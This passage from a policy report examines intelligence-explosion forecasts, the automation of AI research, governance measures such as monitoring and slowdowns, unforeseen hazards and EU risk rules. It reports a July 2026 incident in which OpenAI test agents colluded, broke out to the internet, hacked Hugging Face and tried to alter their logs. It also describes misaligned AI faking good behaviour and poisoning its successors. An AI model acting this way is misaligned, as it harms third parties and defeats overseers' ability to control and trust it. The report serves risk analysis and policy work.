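The historical data may also make r look higher than it is. Researchers and computing power both increased rapidly in the period Ho and Whitfill studied, so it's hard to tell how much of the progress came from each. Chan and colleagues mention the *transformer*, the design behind most language models, which brings large gains when a developer has a lot of computing power but relatively small gains when it has little. If many software advances work only with more chips, automated researchers with a fixed number of chips would achieve less than the historical record suggests.

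Other errors could make estimates of r too low. Most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's initial training. They may also undervalue the quality of researchers relative to their number, since one genius might solve a problem that a million mediocre researchers could not.

Counting the researchers is difficult too. Ho and Whitfill counted the people who published papers in each field, which misses contributors from neighbouring fields. Economists have also mostly tested such equations on technologies that grew by a few per cent a year, so applying them to growth many times faster is a big extrapolation. The five-week figure shows what would follow from plausible assumptions, but it isn't a forecast.

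### Chips, data and missing skills

The calculation leaves out possible shortages of computing power and data. Automated researchers need chips to test their ideas as well as to run. If a laboratory had a million of them but only enough chips for a thousand experiments at a time, most would have to wait to test their ideas.

How serious this is depends on the size of the experiments. Chan and colleagues say the limited evidence suggests a software-driven explosion is impossible if experiments need proportionally more computing power as the largest models grow. But researchers can sometimes predict how a large model will behave by training small ones, and AI might improve those predictions. Chan and colleagues say settling the question will take more data.

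Training data could also run short. The supply of internet text is growing too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress past 2028. Developers can get around this in mathematics and coding, where a model can attempt a problem many times and learn from the attempts that pass an automatic check. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes how developers keep the AI-generated problems whose answers are verified and train later models on them.

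This method may not work for skills that are harder to check. *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence*, a forum post, argues that it is impossible to become good at most things without practice, and that AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise most tasks. According to the post, better learning methods wouldn't make up for the missing data, and simulations wouldn't either, partly because AI researchers could not judge success at tasks they did not yet understand.

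An explosion might therefore produce AI that is extraordinarily good at designing algorithms but much less capable of running a business or a biology laboratory. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration limited to easily checked tasks is more likely in the near term than a general one, although it could later spread to other skills. A limited acceleration could still be dangerous, because many software skills are useful for hacking.

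Tasks that AI cannot do might also slow the whole process. If AI does 90% of the research work instantly, but people need as long as before for the remaining 10%, the whole process becomes only ten times as fast. Chan and colleagues cite a theoretical study in which sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research overcomes such obstacles, but they acknowledge that nobody has good data on which tasks will stay difficult.

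### The length of each generation

Improvements take time even when AI systems do all the work. Training a frontier model can take three months or more, but in the calculation behind the five-week figure, software quality eventually doubles in about two weeks.

Ord calls the time needed to complete one round of the loop the *generation time*, and shows that it determines what kind of explosion is possible. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff illustrated the extreme case in 1985. Suppose AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years. They then think twice as fast, so they achieve the next doubling in one year, the one after that in six months, and so on. These times add up to four years, when the computers would be infinitely fast.

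In practice, a generation can't take zero time, because people or machines still have to train models and make chips. If each generation takes at least a month, there can be at most 12 in a year. Each might bring an enormous improvement, but the total would still be finite. Ord concludes that growth can be faster than exponential without going to infinity, and he is not sure that anyone in the field expects AI to actually become infinitely capable.

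If generation times have a minimum, Ord's argument rules out an explosion in Cunningham and colleagues' mathematical sense, but not the five-week scenario. Companies could improve the same model repeatedly without training a new one from scratch, or make each new model a much larger advance. If progress were ten times faster than today, a three-month training run would separate successive models by as much progress as now takes two and a half years. Ord worries that with jumps that large, society would lose the chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems before much more powerful ones arrived.

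### Whether acceleration has begun

AI already does a large share of the work inside the companies that build it. At Anthropic, its share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Chan and colleagues report that, by Anthropic's measure, AI completed 26% of the company's AI research and development with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. Anthropic's own models made the ratings behind this measure, which is a reason for some caution about the exact number.

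Even if that 26% of the work took no time at all, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast, assuming the rest took as long as before. The share's rapid increase is more striking than its level. Chan and colleagues say that some tentative extrapolations suggest AI will automate months-long research projects in mid-2028. But they report that GPT-6 failed some debugging tasks that OpenAI's experienced researchers could complete in hours or days.

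Cunningham and colleagues try to calculate whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. They roughly estimate that acceleration becomes self-sustaining if each additional point makes AI research at least 15% more productive.

The paper then compares this with what has happened. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025. In a survey, Anthropic's engineers said that using Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well short of 15%, which would have required more than a ninefold gain. According to the paper, even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but the gain per point has probably been increasing, so the average since early 2025 may understate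 the current strength of the loop.

The 15% threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues assume that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result to a third each year, but they also list an estimate of a tenth. Using that estimate and changing nothing else lowers the threshold to about 7%, so a gain of 9% would be enough. The calculation therefore only weakly supports their view that acceleration probably wasn't self-sustaining.

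Ramez Naam, a technology writer and novelist, is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he estimates that the loop would have to be about 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. In Cunningham and colleagues' calculation, it would have to be only about 1.7 times stronger to move from 9% to 15%. The two estimates use different methods, and Naam acknowledges that he could be wrong.

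*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, a post on Noahpinion, which also published Naam's essay, summarises his other reasons. He argued that OpenAI's data show AI automating only short pieces of research, that diminishing returns make each further gain harder, and that faster progress requires exponentially more money and chips. He also saw no sign yet that AI progress was accelerating.

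That last reason has become weaker since September 2026. Anthropic had found no sustained doubling of its pace by then, but Woodhouse writes in *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming* that it later acknowledged its pace could be twice that of 2024 and 2025. METR also studied data from inside the company. In the findings that Noahpinion quotes, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused an acceleration in late 2025, and guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, "perhaps ≈80%".

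If the pace has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, progress without AI would have been only about 1.2 times as fast as before. This is much better evidence of a working loop than the amount of code AI writes. But METR used Anthropic's internal measure of ability and data that outsiders cannot check, and it described the 80% as a guess.

Woodhouse argues that if the pace really has doubled, Anthropic has largely met its own definition of recursive self-improvement. But a twofold increase is far below the tenfold increase in the five-week scenario, and it would not show that progress could keep accelerating with a fixed supply of chips. Noahpinion reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that AI progress has sped up but argue that each unit of it has become more expensive. Progress can speed up despite rising costs if companies keep spending more.

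The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects the obstacles to disappear suddenly. He argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where models went from failing at simple addition in 2023 to producing a claimed solution to one of the field's most famous problems in 2026. The comparison is imperfect because a computer can often check a proof quickly, while the value of a new training method may only become clear after a long and expensive experiment.

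Many people moved their forecasts earlier after METR's report. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the probability that AI can fully automate AI research in 2027 at a little under 50%. He thinks some people are overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the most likely outcome. Forecasts were lower in August 2025, when experts in a METR pilot study gave a median 20% chance that growth in effective compute, a measure that counts both chips and better algorithms, would triple by 2029. Experienced forecasters with strong records gave 8%.

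### When fast progress becomes uncontrolled

Rapid AI progress could remain under control only while people understand each new system, decide whether to build the next one, and are able to stop. OpenAI warned in its 2023 safety framework that a burst of capability gains "could outstrip our ability to anticipate and react", according to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*.

Suppose a government needs 18 months to write a safety rule after a danger appears. If AI progress were ten times faster than today, those 18 months would bring 15 years' worth of progress at today's pace, and the rule might cover systems that nobody uses any more. Chan and colleagues worry that AI progress could outpace rule-making in this way for biological attacks, cyberattacks and unemployment.

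The mismatch differs between fields. AI might find and repair software flaws as quickly as it helps attackers use them. In biology, AI could speed up vaccine design, but delivering vaccines to millions of people would remain slow. The danger also depends on the order in which abilities and safeguards arrive. It would be greater, for example, if models became useful for making biological weapons before developers had adequate safeguards against misuse.

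Automating AI research could weaken human oversight even if it doesn't speed up progress much. As people do less of the research, they have fewer chances to notice problems and may lose the expertise to fix them. Chan and colleagues fear that a misaligned system could "poison" the development of its successors. The secret loyalties described in the coup report work similarly, except that a person deliberately gives the system its hidden aim.

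The paper's main example of weak oversight is an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI gave about 1,200 AI agents a set of hacking tests to complete in isolation from one another. The agents instead coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, and then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to obtain private information. They also tried to alter the records of what they had done. The incident did not require an intelligence explosion, but such behaviour would be harder to detect and stop if the agents were more capable and were also building the next generation of models.

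Fast progress could also turn a small lead into a large one. If one company is three months ahead of its rival and both are moving ten times as fast as today, that lead is worth two and a half years of progress at today's pace. Chan and colleagues warn that a country with such a lead could gain a decisive military advantage, and that rivals who expected this might attack first. Governments could therefore start a war because they believed an explosion was coming, even if they were mistaken.

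None of these outcomes is certain. AI might become superhuman in mathematics and hacking long before it does in everything else, which would give society more time. AI could also speed up safety research, and competitors might copy new abilities quickly enough to prevent one company or country from getting far ahead. Ord still expects AI to speed up the development of dangerous abilities more than it speeds up safety work, deliberation within companies or society's ability to respond.

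### Monitoring and slowing automated research

Chan and colleagues want governments to know how far automation has gone, have ways to slow it down, and prepare for the consequences. Outsiders now rely largely on what companies choose to publish. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring companies to report how much research AI does, how quickly their algorithms are improving, and how they divide their spending between people, experiments and AI researchers. The reports would also cover incidents involving AI systems that companies use only internally.

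Independent inspectors could work inside the companies, as US Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors do at nuclear power plants. They might also test systems before a company uses them for its own research. This would close a gap in rules that apply only once a model is public, since a model could help build its successor months before its release.

To slow an explosion, governments could require safety measures before research continues or limit how much AI capabilities may increase in a given period. They could also prepare to pause particular work in a data centre, and require companies to test risky systems on networks with no outside connection. Ord mentions similar measures, including monthly speed limits and compulsory pauses at certain levels of ability. But a speed limit requires a reliable way to measure AI progress, and researchers still disagree about how to do that. Chan and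 colleagues admit that it is difficult even to define precisely when an intelligence explosion starts.

People inside the industry have also supported such measures. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and chief scientists from several companies, as Clark notes on his website. They asked for tools that would make a deliberate slowdown possible, and many people can support building those tools without agreeing on when to use them.

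A country would find it hard to keep to a slowdown if it suspected another of cheating. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend researching ways to verify agreements, sharing information about incidents, and simulating a crisis in war games. They also want emergency plans for mass unemployment, international conflict and loss of control.

The power to slow AI research could be abused. Chan and colleagues point out that badly written rules might let a government hold back every company except one it favours. Safety rules could then create the exclusive access to advanced AI that the coup report warns about. To preserve checks on power, they suggest publishing key information about the AI systems governments use, requiring those systems to follow the law, and giving citizens AI tools to detect and challenge abuses. Because legal and institutional safeguards can take years to set up, they want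 governments to begin before anyone knows whether an intelligence explosion will happen.

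## The case that further hazards remain unseen

An intelligence explosion could set off a technology explosion if millions of AI researchers also worked on fields such as chemistry, engineering and weapons. The philosopher Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse wrote *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) for Forethought, which also published the report on coups. They argue that a technology explosion would bring many dangers in quick succession, and that nobody can list them all in advance.

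### Ten grand challenges

MacAskill and Moorhouse call the most important of these developments "grand challenges". A grand challenge could make life much better or much worse, now or in the future, depending on how people handle it. The definition includes opportunities, so their list covers more than hazards.

| Grand challenge | An example from the paper |
|---|---|
| AI takeover | Misaligned AI systems fake good behaviour until they can take control |
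| Highly destructive technologies | One deadly insect-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit in a large aircraft hangar |
| Power-concentrating mechanisms | A company builds an automated army from scratch |
| Value lock-in mechanisms | A regime stores its values in AI supporters whose loyalty never wavers |
| AI agents and digital minds | If every copy of an AI system had a vote, the systems that copied themselves fastest would win elections |
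| Space governance | One country takes the resources of the solar system and dominates the others without a war |
| New competitive pressures | The countries most willing to cut corners on safety grow fastest |
| Epistemic disruption (damage to how people reason) | People stop listening to good arguments because AI can argue for anything |
| Abundance | A few people keep wealth that could have made everyone rich |
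| Unknown unknowns | None, by definition |

Catastrophic misuse falls mostly under destructive technologies, and coups under the concentration of power. An intelligence explosion is what makes all these challenges urgent, so it is not listed as one of them. Many of the challenges are not really about AI, and MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that most problems of the Industrial Revolution were not about steam engines either. For example, people might eventually have to settle who owns the asteroids even without a technology explosion, but such an explosion could leave them only a few years to do it.

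"Unknown unknowns" is a two-paragraph entry for hazards that nobody has identified. MacAskill and Moorhouse write that their list leaves out technologies nobody has imagined yet, "which might be most of them". They think new ideas are even harder to predict than new technologies, because people still poorly understand some basic subjects, such as quantum gravity, consciousness, ethics and decision theory (the study of how to choose rationally).

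A breakthrough in one of these subjects could change how people see the other challenges. For example, if scientists discovered what makes a system conscious, they might find that companies had been mistreating billions of AI systems, or that no AI system had ever felt anything.

The entry supports its claim with a thought experiment in which all the intellectual progress of the century after 1925 happens by 1935. MacAskill and Moorhouse think many of the main challenges arising from that progress were not even close to foreseeable in 1925, however hard someone tried. This is more convincing for some challenges than for others. Hardly anyone in 1925 could have predicted arguments about social media, but H. G. Wells had described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel.

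### A century of technology in ten years

The case for unseen hazards depends partly on how fast technology would advance. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a century of progress in less than a decade, starting soon after AI systems collectively match human researchers. They illustrate this by imagining the last century happening ten times faster. In that version, the first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project begins. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer a Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that with only 24 hours to decide, they would probably have chosen a much riskier course.

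The danger comes from the things that can't speed up with the rest, such as human thought and official procedures. If everything sped up equally, the same events would happen sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the situation to living through the last century while awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. As an example of a slow procedure, they note that US regulators met to consider Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine in 2020 almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the rules required 15 days' public notice.

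To estimate how much research it would take to make a century of progress in a decade, they use the same kind of growth equation as Chan and colleagues, with values that economists have estimated for the whole economy. Researchers partly duplicate each other's work, so research effort would have to jump about 21.5-fold to make progress ten times as fast. Effort would then have to keep growing, because ideas get harder to find. Human research effort now grows by about 4% a year, which is enough to sustain the present pace, so sustaining ten times that pace would require growth of about 40% a year. Ten years of such growth would multiply effort by another 29. Together, the jump and the growth come to a roughly 600-fold increase.

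MacAskill and Moorhouse then ask how much AI research effort could grow in the ten years after it matches that of humans. In their conservative scenario, developers can't get enough electricity for larger training runs, and AI research does not set off a self-sustaining loop. Better algorithms still make AI 10,000 times more efficient over the decade, and companies run it on 1,000 times as much computing power. Research effort therefore grows ten-million-fold, over 16,000 times the increase required. According to the equation, this would bring more than 300 years of progress.

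A 10,000-fold improvement in software is large for a scenario described as "conservative". A later passage in the paper puts the growth at ten billion-fold under what seem to be similar assumptions. The exact figure deserves little trust, but even the lower one leaves a very wide margin.

The margin shrinks when the calculation includes equipment and experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse treat research as 70% thinking and 30% physical work and equipment, roughly matching labour's share of research spending. If the physical part did not grow, the thinking would have to increase about 7,000-fold by their equation. They allow for 10,000-fold, which is still only a thousandth of their conservative projection.

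A more serious problem, which appears in a footnote, is that some experiments can't begin until others have finished, and a two-year trial takes two years no matter how many researchers are waiting for the result. In a simple model of this constraint, a ten million-fold increase in effort makes progress only about 13 times as fast, and MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that "the case no longer seems clear". Progress would reach that pace only at the end of the decade. If effort grew at a steady rate, the average pace would be about seven times today's, so ten years would bring about 70 years' progress, or less if ideas also got harder to find.

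They still consider a century of progress in a decade more likely than not. One reason is that overall progress is an average across fields, so mathematics, computer science and simulation could advance quickly while drug trials remained slow. AI systems could also spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work on designing the most useful experiments and analysing the results.

The first reply supports the claim about the pace of progress better than the claim that hazards remain unseen. If a century's worth of progress came mostly in mathematics and software, it would create fewer new substances and machines than the century after 1925 did, and so fewer physical surprises. But the case for unseen hazards doesn't depend on a full century of progress, because fifty years of new technology in a decade would still leave people little time to notice side effects.

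### Amodei's catchall

Amodei also has a residual category, indirect effects, which is the last of his five groups of dangers. He calls it a "catchall for unknown unknowns" and is thinking mainly of harm that follows from good developments, such as faster science. He gives three examples but accepts that no list of such harms could be complete.

Rapid progress in biology is one possible source of further hazards. People might live much longer or become more intelligent, but an attempt to make them smarter could also make them less stable or more eager for power. Amodei is also troubled by some of the risks of copying human minds into software.

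AI could also change daily life in unhealthy ways. It might invent a religion and convert millions of people, or most people might become addicted to talking with it. Amodei imagines someone whose AI system watches their every move and tells them what to do and say. The person's life might go well, but they would have no freedom and could take no pride in their achievements.

Amodei's remaining example is that people might struggle to find meaning in a world where AI does everything better than they do. He thinks they could manage, as long as society stops measuring people's worth by what they earn.

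These examples are no longer unknown unknowns, because he has described them. They are useful mainly as a sample of the hazards that a list about weapons and dictators would leave out. They could happen without anyone intending harm, and people might agree to every step.

Amodei hopes people can use trustworthy AI to anticipate and prevent such problems. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that it makes sense to leave some problems to future AI, but they argue that others will arrive before AI is good enough to solve them. Leaders may also ignore the AI's advice or lack permission to use the system.

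Some solutions also work only if people start early. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major new agreements on outer space by about 2027, and the last significant one stayed in force almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. Agreements to share power are easiest to reach before anyone knows who will have it. A country with a 20% chance of controlling everything might accept a guaranteed 20% share, but it would have no reason to share once it had won.

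### Hazards that people recognised late

People have overlooked serious hazards before. In 1928 chemists working for General Motors developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as a safe coolant for refrigerators. CFCs hardly react with anything, so they don't burn and have very low toxicity, but they also last long enough to drift into the stratosphere. Sunlight breaks them apart there, and the chlorine they release destroys the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet radiation.

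Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out in 1974 that CFCs could damage the ozone layer, 46 years after the chemicals were invented. Tests for fire and poison could not have revealed this, because the stability that made CFCs safe in a kitchen also let them reach the stratosphere intact.

The risk of nuclear winter went unnoticed for decades. The United States used atomic bombs in 1945, but scientists including Paul Crutzen, Richard Turco and Carl Sagan did not warn until the early 1980s that smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and ruin harvests around the world. By then, governments had built tens of thousands of warheads.

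Scientists still disagree about how severe a nuclear winter would be. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a catastrophic one is unlikely even after a full-scale war with today's arsenals, but much more likely if a much larger industry built far more warheads. People may therefore overlook a possible hazard for decades and then overestimate it once they notice it.

Mirror bacteria are a more hopeful example because scientists recognised the danger before anyone had made them. Many molecules in living things can take a left-handed or right-handed form, and life uses only one form of each. A bacterium made of the opposite forms might escape immune defences. In December 2024, Adamala and colleagues warned in *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life* that such bacteria could cause deadly infections in people, animals and plants, and advised against creating them. Some of these scientists had previously worked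 towards making mirror cells.

The warning soon appeared in lists of AI risks. Three months later, MacAskill and Moorhouse briefly mentioned "mirrored" bacteria as something people might one day build with atomically precise manufacturing.

These examples are a biased sample, because people remember the hazards that surprised them. A fair count would also include false alarms and dangers that someone foresaw early, such as the intelligence explosion that Good described in 1965. The examples show that people sometimes recognise hazards late, but they are weak evidence of how often this happens.

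Recognizing a hazard late would do more harm if technology sped up and the study of its side effects did not. If CFC production had grown ten times as fast while atmospheric chemists worked at their normal pace, much more of the damage would have happened before Molina and Rowland's warning in 1974. But AI might help chemists find such problems sooner, since that warning relied heavily on theory and calculation.

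### Bostrom's urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a more general reason to expect surprises. He compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. The balls drawn so far have been white, for beneficial technologies, or grey, for harmful and mixed ones. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes largely to luck, and people can't put a ball back once they have drawn it.

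Bostrom's main example is nuclear weapons. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which take a large industrial effort to produce. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a bomb at home from common materials. Terrorists and disturbed individuals could have destroyed cities, and governments might have found no way to stop them. Physicists could not have known before doing the research that a bomb would be so hard to make.

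Suppose, for illustration, that one in every 1,000 major inventions in the urn is a black ball, and that people make 1,000 major inventions in a century. The chance of drawing at least one black ball is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. If faster progress brought all 1,000 inventions within ten years, the chance would be the same, but people would have a tenth of the time to respond to each one.

The time matters because Bostrom says a black ball is destructive only "by default". A society might survive if it already had the right protection, such as a way to detect home-made bombs. MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly want people to develop protective technologies as early as possible.

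Bostrom's urn analogy, in which a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, explains how an unseen hazard could be fatal, but it is weak evidence that one exists. A long run without a black ball is what we would expect if the urn contained none. That run is not very reassuring either, because a civilisation that had drawn a black ball might not have survived to record it.

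### What published lists leave out

The average list of AI risks in Slattery and colleagues' database covers only a third of their risk categories, and even the fullest list in the 2025 version covered just 19 of the 24. MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, reported that in the first version, which had just over 700 entries, even the most thorough list overlooked about 30% of the risks that appeared across all the lists.

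The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) reports that the December 2025 version of the database added nine documents and about 200 risk categories. Some of these categories may describe familiar dangers in new words, so the number of entries can grow faster than the number of distinct hazards.

Even if every list has gaps, the lists together may cover every hazard. Suppose each of the 65 documents in the 2025 version had the same independent chance of including a particular hazard. If that chance were one in three, the hazard would almost certainly appear in at least one document. But AI welfare and rights appear in only 3% of the documents. A hazard with a 3% chance of appearing in each document would be missing from all 65 about 14% of the time, and one with a 1% chance would be missing about half the time.

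Real authors read each other's lists and often have similar backgrounds, so they are likely to share blind spots. The calculation therefore probably underestimates how often they would all miss the same obscure hazard.

About 700 of OpenAI's test agents joined the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Slattery and colleagues had already included collusion between AI systems under "multi-agent risks" in 2025, but only 5% of the documents they reviewed covered that category, so researchers had identified the hazard but given it little attention.

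Someone who consults many lists will catch more of these neglected hazards than someone who relies on one, but will still miss any hazard that nobody who wrote the lists has imagined.

### Ord's estimate for unforeseen risks

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Toby Ord estimated the chance that each of several dangers, including unforeseen risks, would cause an existential catastrophe within the next 100 years.

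| Source of risk | Ord's 2020 estimate |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| All risks together | 1 in 6 |

Ord considered unforeseen risks as dangerous as engineered pandemics and more than 30 times as dangerous as nuclear war. He offered these estimates as rough orders of magnitude. To explain why he gave unforeseen risks so much weight, he asked readers to imagine that scientists in 1930 had listed the existential risks of the next hundred years. They would have missed most of the human-made risks in his book.

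This argument supports taking unforeseen risks seriously, but someone who accepted it could just as well put the risk at 1 in 10 or 1 in 300 as at 1 in 30. Critics also have little to examine, because nobody has described how an unforeseen danger would work, whereas they can ask how an engineered virus would spread. Fodor (2020), in a critical review of the book, concentrates on AI and engineered pandemics, which he treats as the two major sources of risk.

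In *The Precipice revisited*, Ord (2024) updated his assessment of four risks, which were climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and AI. He thought the risk from climate change was falling and the risk of nuclear war had risen. The four did not include unforeseen risks.

A technology explosion would give reasons both to raise and to lower the estimate. If this century contained several centuries' worth of inventions, it would bring more chances for a fatal surprise. But people might also have better protection, and AI systems that could spot dangers early.

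### Objections to an open-ended category

A fair objection to the claim that unseen hazards exist is that nobody could refute it. Even after 50 years without surprises, a believer could say that one was still to come. But researchers could test whether current lists of hazards are good enough. They could save a copy of a list today, record every serious AI incident for the next five years, and count how many fit none of its categories. The categories would need to be narrow, because a heading such as "malicious actors" could cover almost any crime. Even then, the test would mostly capture smaller incidents and might reveal little about rare catastrophes.

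Another objection is that people could justify any measure by appealing to an unseen hazard. Bostrom's paper, for example, describes a "high-tech panopticon" meant to protect a world where individuals could cause mass destruction. Everyone would wear a device that lets the authorities monitor what they do. Such a system would be extremely useful to someone planning a coup. Bostrom does not recommend building it now and acknowledges that it could be abused.

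The possibility of unknown dangers also counts against such measures, because a surveillance system built to guard against them could have unknown dangers of its own. A sensible rule is to ask whether a measure's benefits against hazards people can already name would outweigh its drawbacks. If they would, the chance that it also helps against an unseen hazard is a bonus. People should be suspicious of a measure if an unseen hazard is the only reason for it.

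### Preparing without knowing the hazard

Some defences work without an exact description of the danger, despite critics' further complaint that the claim gives no guidance because nobody can design a defence against an undescribed danger. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend systems that detect new pathogens, stocks of protective equipment, and lamps whose ultraviolet light disinfects indoor air. These could help against a new disease but would do nothing against other kinds of hazard.

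Better decision-making would help with a wider range of hazards. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest building AI tools that forecast events and check arguments. They also want officials to have access to the best AI systems, because in 2025 British and American civil servants in sensitive areas could not easily use publicly available models. Governments could agree in advance on a sign that an intelligence explosion has started, such as AI doing half of machine learning researchers' work. Otherwise, people might treat each small advance as normal and never decide that the situation has changed.

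MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that much of this preparation would waste little if an intelligence explosion never comes. They compare it to home insurance, which nobody can buy once the house is on fire. The comparison fits giving civil servants access to AI better than it fits their proposals for slowing the explosion, because a slowdown could delay medical advances and other benefits.

One of those proposals is to start the intelligence explosion earlier. If developers improved algorithms faster now, fewer improvements would be left to find later, and the fastest period of progress might be less extreme. This could give people more time with helpful AI before the worst dangers arrive. But it could also just make those dangers arrive sooner, so it is much riskier than improving air filters or speeding up official procedures.

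### Structured speculation

People can also try to identify unseen hazards. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) divides catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that "God alone knows". It recommends that analysts keep inventing detailed scenarios so that people can imagine more catastrophes before they happen.

People who argue that further hazards remain unseen contrast AI with medicine. When a company tests a new drug, doctors already know that it might damage the liver and how to measure the damage. They are mainly uncertain about how often it will happen. With advanced AI, analysts may not know what to look for. They may also assume that nothing can be worse than the worst thing that has already happened, a mistake called the *Lucretius problem*.

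Carpenter and colleagues propose that an agency write a detailed story about one catastrophe. Insurance underwriters would then judge how likely the catastrophe is and how much damage it would do, and revise their estimates as real events occur. The agency would combine the results into an overall estimate of the risk, publish it with the story, and then write another story.

The US government already uses a similar exercise for terrorism. It asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta, and specified the street corner, the amount of explosive and the direction of the wind. An insurer can use these details to work out which of its customers would be affected. It couldn't do that if it were asked only about "a terrorist attack".

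The procedure could reduce exaggerated fears as well as complacency, because a frightening story may turn out to depend on several unlikely steps. Carpenter and colleagues see value in keeping the people who write the stories independent of those who estimate the probabilities. AI companies could use a similar process, and some rules already require them to look for risks that are not on a fixed list.

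Carpenter and colleagues accept that their method cannot remove deep uncertainty. It is also limited as a way to find entirely new hazards, because each round of storytelling begins with a category of catastrophe. Their examples are all familiar ones, namely attacks on infrastructure, failures of the energy system, biological weapons and military escalation. Analysts who start from these categories will probably learn more about known dangers than about new ones. They might do better by asking specialists in other fields what worries them, since the warnings about mirror bacteria came largely from biologists.

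## Which hazards the laws and company frameworks name

The European Union, California and New York have all passed laws that require developers of the most capable models to assess severe risks. Companies may have no duty to look for a hazard that these laws omit. The large AI companies also publish their own frameworks. All of these laws and frameworks mention biological weapons and many mention automated AI research, but most leave out coups.

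### Four risks that every signatory must assess

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". These are risks that come specifically from the abilities of the most advanced models and could significantly affect the EU market, for example by harming public health, security or society as a whole.

That definition gives a company little idea of what to test. In July 2025 the European Commission therefore released a code of practice, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes as a voluntary tool for complying with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Signing commits a company to a detailed procedure, though it does not prove that the company complies with the law.

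Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, name four risks that signatories must always assess:

- *Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear*: the model makes attacks or accidents much easier to cause or much more damaging.
- *Loss of control*: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- *Cyber offence*: the model enables large, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
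- *Harmful manipulation*: the model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

The laws and company frameworks cover catastrophic misuse well. They don't list coups, although some ways of staging one would count as manipulation. In Forethought's scenario of the hacked AI adviser, for example, the plotters use the adviser to distort the beliefs of military officers. A coup by obedient drones would not count as manipulation, because it doesn't require persuading anyone.

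An intelligence explosion has no entry either. The Code instead lists the ability to automate AI research as a *source* of systemic risk, a factor that could give rise to a risk alone or with other factors. This is close to treating it as an amplifier. The description of loss of control also mentions models that create or improve AI by themselves. A signatory therefore has to consider whether automated research could leave people unable to control a model, but it does not have to treat rapid progress as a harm in itself, even if one company gained an enormous lead over its rivals as a result.

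### Searching for risks beyond the four

The Code also requires signatories to look for other systemic risks. This works as a residual category, and it comes with a procedure.

Signatories begin by listing risks that their model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. They must draw on the Code's examples, which include major accidents, damage to democratic processes and "concentration of power". They must also consider past incidents, near misses, what they know about similar models, and any relevant information from the EU's AI Office and its panel of independent experts.

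The signatory then analyses each risk on the list. To count as systemic, a risk must be specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread widely across the *value chain* (the businesses and people who build on the model or use it). The signatory also considers, for example, whether the harm would be fast, hard to reverse or possible for a few people to cause.

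After deciding which risks are systemic, the signatory adds the four compulsory ones. It then writes scenarios for each risk, estimates how serious the risk is, and decides whether it is acceptable. If a risk is unacceptable, the signatory adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. It must complete the whole process at least once before putting a model on the market.

Suppose a company applies this procedure to the possibility that its chief executive will use a model to seize power. Concentration of power is one of the examples, so the company has to consider it. A coup would be hard to reverse, and a few people could carry it out. But the company might argue that a plot using a private copy of the model would never spread across the value chain, and drop the risk for that reason. That argument would be much weaker for a secret loyalty in a model sold to thousands of customers. The procedure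 is therefore more likely to catch secret loyalties than exclusive access, although the Code defines "use" of a model to include use by its developer.

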